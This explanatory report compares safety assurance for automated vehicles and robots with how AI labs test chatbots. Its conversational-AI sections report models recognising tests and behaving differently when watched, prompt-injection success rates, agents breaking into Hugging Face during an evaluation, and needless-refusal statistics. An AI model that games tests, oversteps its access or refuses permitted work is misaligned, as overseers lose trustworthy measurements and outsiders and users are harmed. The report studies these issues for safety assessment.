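EU approval cannot be based on simulation alone, so the rules list tests that the authority must run or witness. The manufacturer must also submit its acceptance criteria and a statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks.

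The European Commission's 2026 tests for automated parking show how specific such a list can be. Testers place a small object behind a bend, near the top and bottom of a ramp, and in the middle of a parking space, and the car must detect it and stop. The object represents the smallest road user that the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies its size. If the manufacturer specifies the size of an older child, the car might never be tested with a toddler-sized object. The authority can prevent this, because it sets the pass and fail criteria and may demand extra scenarios.

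EU law also imposes a form of staged release. Since 2022, makers have been able to sell driverless vehicles under a small-series scheme that caps registrations at 1,500 a year for each type. If each ran for 3,500 hours a year, as in the taxi example, 1,500 taxis that just met the indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would cause about one death every two years. Taxis ten times as dangerous would cause about five a year. The Commission is lifting the cap for automated parking first. Member states still regulate traffic and local transport services, so vehicle approval alone does not permit a taxi service.

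### UN Regulation 185 and the global technical regulation

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum voted for two parallel sets of rules with different legal effects. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. A six-month period for objections began with the United Nations notice of 30 July 2026 and runs until about 30 January 2027. Unless more than a fifth of the member countries object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force that day. It was still a draft in early December 2026. It will not bind countries that object or that give notice that they won't apply it.

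Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes such regulations as non-binding templates. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of the text after the vote, and a country that decides against adoption must tell the UN why. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China has already published its own mandatory standard, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. A Chinese delegate told the UN working party in January that the national rules build on the draft and add more detailed provisions.

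Both UN texts require a safety case, monitoring in service and a *safety management system*, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling hazards from design to retirement. Auditors check, for example, whether the company's safety policy sets out principles, responsibilities and ways of involving staff. An audit can expose a company where nobody has the power to stop a release, but it can't show whether the taxi brakes for a child, so much depends on how well the authority questions the safety case.

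Authorities will have to start applying Regulation 185 before its guidance document is finished. UNECE's working party has scheduled the document for possible adoption in March 2027, at least a month after the regulation could enter into force. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, described the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

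### Self-certification, permits and the British Act

In the United States, a manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the federal standards, and NHTSA intervenes later if it finds a defect. As Sidley explains, federal law requires those standards to be specific and objective, which a safety case is not. In May 2026, no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. NHTSA is updating its guidance and has proposed chapters on safety cases and monitoring, but the guidance is voluntary and the comment period runs until July 2027.

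The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the US, supported the UN vote but told NHTSA that much of the text could not become US law as written. It mainly objects that reviewing a company's processes depends on the reviewer's judgement and guarantees no minimum level of performance. It also objects to the requirement that a car's driving "shall not cause collisions", because blocked sensors, stopping distances and unpredictable people make some collisions unavoidable for any driving system.

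Safety cases do have the weakness raised in the first objection. But no federal standard yet includes the objective, scenario-based tests that the Alliance would prefer, so the US currently requires neither a review nor a test of how the car drives. Recalls fill part of this gap, but only after a defect has appeared on public roads.

States can also use permits to restrict the conditions in which a driverless car operates, without waiting for a recall. California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger operational design domain for Waymo's service on 21 November 2025, and less than a year later it barred the driverless cars from freeways. However, another state may allow the same software on the same kind of road.

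Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for approving self-driving vehicles in advance and makes one company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives afterwards. The government's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. In 2025 the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

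### What companies must report

In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes promptly. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), this pushes them to keep good logs. The UN texts require prompt reports of serious events as well as periodic reports, and they divide reportable events into "critical" and "significant" occurrences.

The definitions are still disputed. The Alliance complains that one threshold, an injury needing medical attention, could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. Another threshold is whether a vehicle needs towing, but minor sensor damage can immobilise an automated car after a harmless bump. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed measurable criteria, including how much a vehicle's speed changes in the impact, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such criteria would make reports from different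 companies easier to compare.

The Commission also wants companies to track *leading indicators*, which count warning signs, such as near misses, rather than injuries. It tested several on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance was the better of the two indicators with reported results. It ranked a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

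Suppose an indicator flags 80% of crashes and 20% of normal driving. It would be useful for spotting trends but poor for judging single events. In a million ten-second stretches of driving with ten crashes, it would flag eight crashes and about 200,000 harmless stretches. A company should watch whether the total number of flags rises after a release, and investigate only the most extreme cases in detail.

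### Correcting the simulator and the safety case

Reports reduce risk only if someone acts on them. Suppose the safety case assumes that a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once every ten hours of driving, and the simulator predicts that the taxi will stop less than a metre from her in one of every 1,000 such encounters. The fleet should then have 10,000 encounters and ten close stops in its first 100,000 hours. If the logs instead show 20,000 encounters and 60 close stops, the encounters are twice as frequent as assumed, and each is three times as likely as predicted to end in a close stop.

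In the logs, encounters are twice as common as the maker assumed, so the maker has to double the weight of this scenario. Close stops are also three times as likely per encounter as in simulation, so the simulator is wrong about the taxi or the pedestrians. Engineers can rebuild the 60 cases in simulation to find out why. If the simulated brakes respond too quickly, the engineers have to correct the brake model and repeat every test that relied on it, including those the taxi passed. Until then, the affected results can't support the claim.

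The UN's experts are working on guidance for turning in-service reports into test scenarios. Finding the cause of a failure could become harder as makers adopt *end-to-end* systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. In October 2026 Japan asked the working group to consider special provisions for these systems, partly because investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or trace its cause. The argument in the miniature safety case also becomes harder to check for such a car, because engineers can no longer test detecting the pedestrian and deciding to brake as separate steps.

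### When the case follows the decision

A company usually writes a safety case for a machine that it has already built and wants to release, so the people writing it have a strong incentive to look for supporting evidence and stop once they have enough. In the best-known example, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the exercise as paperwork.

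Independent review is the usual remedy. At Waymo, one team runs the evaluations and another writes the safety case. The people responsible for each evaluation method check that the safety case describes it correctly, and another reviewer looks for bias. Favarò and colleagues argue that this separation also helps to find defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the safety case. But all of these people work for Waymo and share its interest in releasing the car.

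Outside reviewers have less of that interest, but they can still fail. QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod project, endorsed the work without reading the main reports. A reviewer needs time, access to the raw data and the power to withhold approval. Paying reviewers for finding defeaters rather than for completing the review would also help. Britain's Act adds a deterrent by making it a crime for a company to withhold or falsify information relevant to a vehicle's safety.

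The company can also choose, for each important assumption, a measurement that would show it to be false, and a limit for that measurement. This remedy doesn't depend on anyone's impartiality at the time of release. For example, the company might assume that remote assistants give a wrong answer at most once in 1,000 questions. This assumption matters because a wrong answer preceded one of Waymo's school-bus violations. If reviewers check 500 answers and find five wrong, they can reject the assumption even if no car has hit anyone. If it were true, a sample of 500 would contain at most 0.5 wrong answers on average, and five or more would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 samples.

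The company then has to act on the result, for instance by stopping its cars from asking remote assistants about school buses until it has found the cause. The Commission's October proposals would explicitly require findings from service to lead to corrective action and a review of the vehicle's approval.

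## How the standards for conversational systems differ

Chatbots run on *language models*, neural networks that learn to produce text from large amounts of it. A harmful reply can usually injure someone only if a person acts on it. No chatbot has to meet a figure like the EU's indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. Laboratories instead publish test results in *system cards*, long reports that accompany each new model, and describe their precautions in *safety frameworks*.

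| Point | Cars and robot arms | Conversational systems |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of failure | Collision or missed detection per mile, hour or encounter | Harmful reply per test request or conversation |
| Severity | Graded by injury | Sorted mostly by topic, with catastrophes treated separately |
| Time to intervene | Seconds, or minutes in a chemical plant | Before the reply appears, or over weeks of conversation |
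| Safe fallback | A controlled stop, which needs space and working parts | A refusal, or a reply from another model |
| Deliberate misuse | Mainly a cybersecurity matter | Central to testing |
| Test environment | Simulators, tracks and roads | The real model with invented or selected requests |
| Numerical target | A failure rate or a comparison with human drivers | Thresholds on dangerous capabilities, seldom a tolerable rate of harm |
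| Legal approval | Required before release in the EU | Documents and incident reports in the EU, but no approval |

### What system cards measure

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September 2026, reports tests on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic counts the replies that don't help with the harm, and the refusals of requests that touch on a sensitive subject but deserve an answer. It also grades longer conversations with a simulated user.

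| Test | Model without instructions | Model on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies to harmful requests | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Needless refusals of legitimate requests | 0% | 0.34% |
| Suicide and self-harm conversations handled appropriately | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Child-safety conversations handled appropriately | 84% (± 6) | 100% |

Both columns describe the same model. The difference comes from the *system prompt*, standing instructions that Anthropic adds to every conversation on claude.ai. It cuts harmful replies from 5.33% of harmful requests to 0.47%, but causes a few needless refusals. Other companies that build products on the model write their own instructions, so their results could differ from both columns. Anthropic also tested the model without the filters and monitoring it uses in service. Those should lower the rates of harmful replies further.

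These are failure rates per demand, because only harmful requests count as exposure. They correspond to the share of emergencies in which a taxi crashes, and don't measure how often emergencies arise. If one message in 1,000 were a harmful request, a billion messages would lead to 4,700 harmful replies at the claude.ai rate and 53,300 at the higher rate.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI built its main tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Such tests are good for comparing two versions of a model, because both would get nearly full marks on an easy test, but they cannot measure how often users get a harmful reply.

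An overall rate also combines harms of very different severity. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model declined to give a drug dose but explained how to make the injection safer, and the graders counted this as a failure. Anthropic says it uses strict grading to catch more kinds of failure. But in the overall percentage, that reply counts as much as help with a violent attack, whereas crash statistics separate minor damage from deaths.

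### A billion messages a day

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov et al., 2025) puts the use of major AI models at well over a billion queries a day. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, a billion queries a day produce 100,000 harmful replies. The fleet of 1,000 taxis in the earlier examples passes a million pedestrians on a working day, so the same rate per encounter would mean 100 dangerous errors a day.

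Most of the 100,000 replies would have no effect. The user may just be curious, ignore the advice, or already have found the same information elsewhere. But if one in 10,000 of the replies led to a death or another grave harm, there would be ten such cases a day, or 3,650 a year. The real share is unknown because a chatbot company, unlike a taxi company counting its collisions, rarely sees what happens after the conversation.

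Conversational systems are much easier to test than cars. By the rule of three, 30,000 replies without a harmful one would show that the rate of harmful replies is below one in 10,000. A developer can generate that many quickly, though a person or another model still has to grade them. It is much harder to show that grave harms are rare enough. At a billion messages a day, one grave harm a year is a rate of one in 365 billion. Showing that the rate is no higher than that would take about 1.1 trillion messages without a grave harm, or three years of the entire traffic.

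### When a refusal is safe

A chatbot that is unsure about a request can decline it, usually leaving the user no worse off, but a driverless taxi that is unsure while moving must still brake, steer or keep driving.

Anthropic's newest models use much the same design as the reactor with its monitor and backup controller. Filters check for high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology, and an older Claude model answers any request they block, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This backup can do far more than a taxi's emergency stop, and false alarms are less disruptive. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never used the older model.

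Anthropic could start with sensitive filters and relax them later because a needless block mainly frustrates the user, whereas a carmaker could not tune an emergency brake this way on public roads. In August 2026, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1.

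However, refusing is not always safe. Someone who mentions suicide may take a flat refusal as a rejection, so Anthropic trains its models to respond with care and suggest people who can help. Conversational errors can also be severe or irreversible. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death. Instructions for making a weapon can spread to any number of people, and nobody can recall them, whereas a collision harms only those nearby.

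A dangerous conversation may last for weeks, but a person can use that time to intervene only if something alerts them. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the same conversation. One OpenAI safeguard combines warning signs across conversations, since a single message often reveals little.

The contrast weakens further when a language model works as an *agent*, a program that takes actions on a computer. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records may leave them split between two systems. Like the taxi in a fast lane, it has to reach a safe state before it stops. OpenAI monitors all use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools for taking such actions. In its internal version of the system, alerts go to staff who can halt the work.

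### Attackers who keep trying

Some chatbot users spend days looking for wording that gets around a refusal, whereas pedestrians do not normally search for a self-driving taxi's blind spots. Other people hide instructions in a web page or email for an agent to read, an attack called *prompt injection*. In OpenAI's tests of these attacks, the share that succeeded against its model fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

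At a success rate of 0.21% per attempt, an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 330 independent attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000. For some other attacks, OpenAI therefore gives the attacker several attempts and counts the model as successful only if it resists all of them.

Unlike a brake's failure rate, which depends on wear and weather, a conversational system's failure rate under attack depends on how hard people try to break it. That rate can jump overnight if someone publishes a method that works, so a month without a successful attack is weaker evidence of future safety than a month without a brake failure. Cars have attackers too, but most dangerous situations on the road are unintentional.

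### Tests that a model can recognise

Developers can test a chatbot on text, the same kind of input it receives in use, so they don't have to simulate physical effects such as rain on a camera lens. This removes much of the reality gap, but test requests still differ from real ones. In Anthropic's longer test conversations, another Claude model plays the user, following a persona and tactics written by the company's policy experts. A real user, such as a frightened teenager, may write quite differently from the simulated one.

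A language model may also notice that it is being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the November release, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Help Net Security reports Anthropic's view that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The effect on a measured rate could be large. For example, a model might give harmful replies to 2% of the dangerous requests it believes are real and to none of those it suspects are tests. If it suspects half of the tests and none of the real requests, the measured rate would be 1%, half the true rate, and running more tests of the same kind would not correct the error.

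One remedy is to base the tests on real work. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and its monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as with the previous model. This resembles running old and new driving software in the same scenes. OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

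Unlike a simulated car crash, a test of an AI agent can also harm outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then imposed strict controls on its training and testing.

### Thresholds on capabilities

For the worst harms, laboratories set thresholds on what a model can do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches the second if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 had reached the first but not the second, and acknowledged some uncertainty.

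Crossing a threshold triggers safeguards. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's framework, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI therefore had to protect the model even during internal use, for instance by encrypting stored copies and monitoring all its tool use.

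This structure resembles the hazard grades of ISO 26262, which also come without a figure for the remaining risk. Laboratories describe that risk in words. The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contain grades such as "low", "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". In September Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". An outsider cannot tell whether "low" means one chance in 100 a year or one in 100,000.

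Unclear thresholds cause similar trouble. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the second biological threshold but asks what test result would have put it over. Even a numerical threshold can leave the result unclear. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether AI doubles the pace of the company's own AI research, and thezvi cites an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold. The day after the model's release, the company acknowledged in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

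The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, follows the same approach. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories must define risk tiers by capability for dangers such as biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks, and may add numerical or verbal estimates of risk. They must also leave a safety margin for test errors and failed safeguards, but the code does not specify how large the margin or the acceptable risk should be. They send the EU's AI Office a report on each model but do not wait for approval. If a model is involved in a death, they have ten days to report it.

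China does set figures, in a technical document that its cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024. A public chatbot has to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 or more test questions. It must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Because these are pass marks on a test and many of the forbidden topics are political, the figures don't amount to a tolerable rate of injury.

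### The argument over numerical risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung examined whether laboratories should state how much risk is too much in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). For example, a risk threshold might limit how much a model may increase the likelihood of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold, because a capability matters only for the harm it could lead to. A stated risk threshold would also let the public compare the risk accepted from AI with that accepted from aircraft or chemical plants, and see when a company had changed its threshold.

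A threshold of this kind would work much like the layers of protection in the reactor example. Suppose a government tolerates one mass-casualty attack with a model's help in 10,000 years. If 100 people a year try to get that help, 1 in 100 gets past the safeguards, and 1 in 1,000 of those then carries out an attack, the expected frequency is

100 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 10⁻³ a year

This is ten times the limit, so the company would have to make its safeguards ten times as reliable or keep the model from becoming so capable.

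The objection to this calculation is that nobody knows its inputs. An engineer can test a thousand valves, but there are very few attacks from which to estimate the last factor. If each of the three factors could be ten times higher or lower, the result ranges from one attack in a million years to one a year. The attempts are also not independent, because a successful attacker can share the method, which raises the 1 in 100 chance towards 1 for everybody. A company that calculates its own risk could also choose inputs that put the result just under the limit.

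Koessler and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to release. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the acceptable level of risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies state a quantitative risk tolerance and translate it into measurable limits for capabilities and safeguards.

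The objection is convincing for rare catastrophes but much less so for everyday harms. A company that handles hundreds of millions of messages a day could grade a random sample and publish the number of harmful replies per million, by severity. The company would still not know what users did with those replies, but it would have a rate for real use. Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards do not provide this rate for ordinary harmful replies.

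### Language models that direct robots

Both sets of standards apply when a language model controls a robot. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2 in July 2026, and *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes it as a high-level brain. It processes video, splits an instruction into steps and passes each step to a second model that moves the motors. If the robot is already holding a full kettle when the model refuses an instruction, the refusal alone does not prevent a spill.

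Much of the safety testing uses the ASIMOV benchmarks. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* introduced the first version and reported a top score of 84.3% for agreement with the desired behaviour. For ASIMOV-2.0, Jindal and colleagues wrote 319 text scenarios and generated 287 short videos in which a safe situation turns dangerous. They also made 164 pairs of an image and a physical limit, such as a maximum weight. For each pair, the model must point to objects the robot can handle safely, and pointing to a forbidden one counts as a violation.

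The best models of September 2025 identified the likely injury from a text description in 92.3% of cases on average. They did worse at predicting an action's effect on safety, with a top score of 74%. Two of the three leading models did far worse with video than with text. Violation rates for the physical limits ranged from 38.6% to 75%. More computing time for reasoning and extra training on these limits both reduced the errors. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 outperforms its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby.

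Even a perfect score would fall far short of showing that a model meets the standards for machinery. By the rule of three, a model with no violations in 164 tests could still have a true violation rate of 1.8%. Even at the lowest safety integrity level, the robot arm in the earlier examples is allowed to miss no more than about one person in two million. Timing is also a problem. ER 2 locates events in a video, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. If it were that late in noticing a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the person would have come 1.5 metres closer, more than the whole separation distance calculated earlier for a robot arm.

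Google DeepMind relies on conventional safeguards to avoid collisions, limit contact forces and keep mobile robots stable. When it introduced the first Gemini Robotics models, it called these classic safety measures and noted that its model could work with the low-level controllers responsible for them (Google DeepMind, 2025). Gemini Robotics ER 2 can stop a humanoid when a person comes close and resume once the area is clear, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* described stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), tells users not to use the models for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transport.

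Conventional safeguards cannot cover everything either. A robot can hand a child a cup of hot coffee while staying within every limit on speed, distance and force. Only a component that understands the scene can prevent this, so the robot's safety depends partly on the language model's judgement, whether or not anyone has certified it. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes ASIMOV-Agentic, a new benchmark for such judgement that measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when uncertain. *ARC* (2026) calls this testing necessary but insufficient, because it measures a model's behaviour and does not determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

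Current models still often make such mistakes. *LEASH* (2026) tested six models as robot controllers on the RoboRisk benchmark and found harm rates from 9.06% to 76.92%. A household robot that met two such hazards a day and did as well as the best model would cause harm about every five and a half days. *LEASH* proposes a safety layer with three checks around the planner. But the planner and the checks share one safety policy, so a hazard that the policy leaves out could pass all three, much as one stuck sensor disabled both the alarm and the shutdown function in the reactor.
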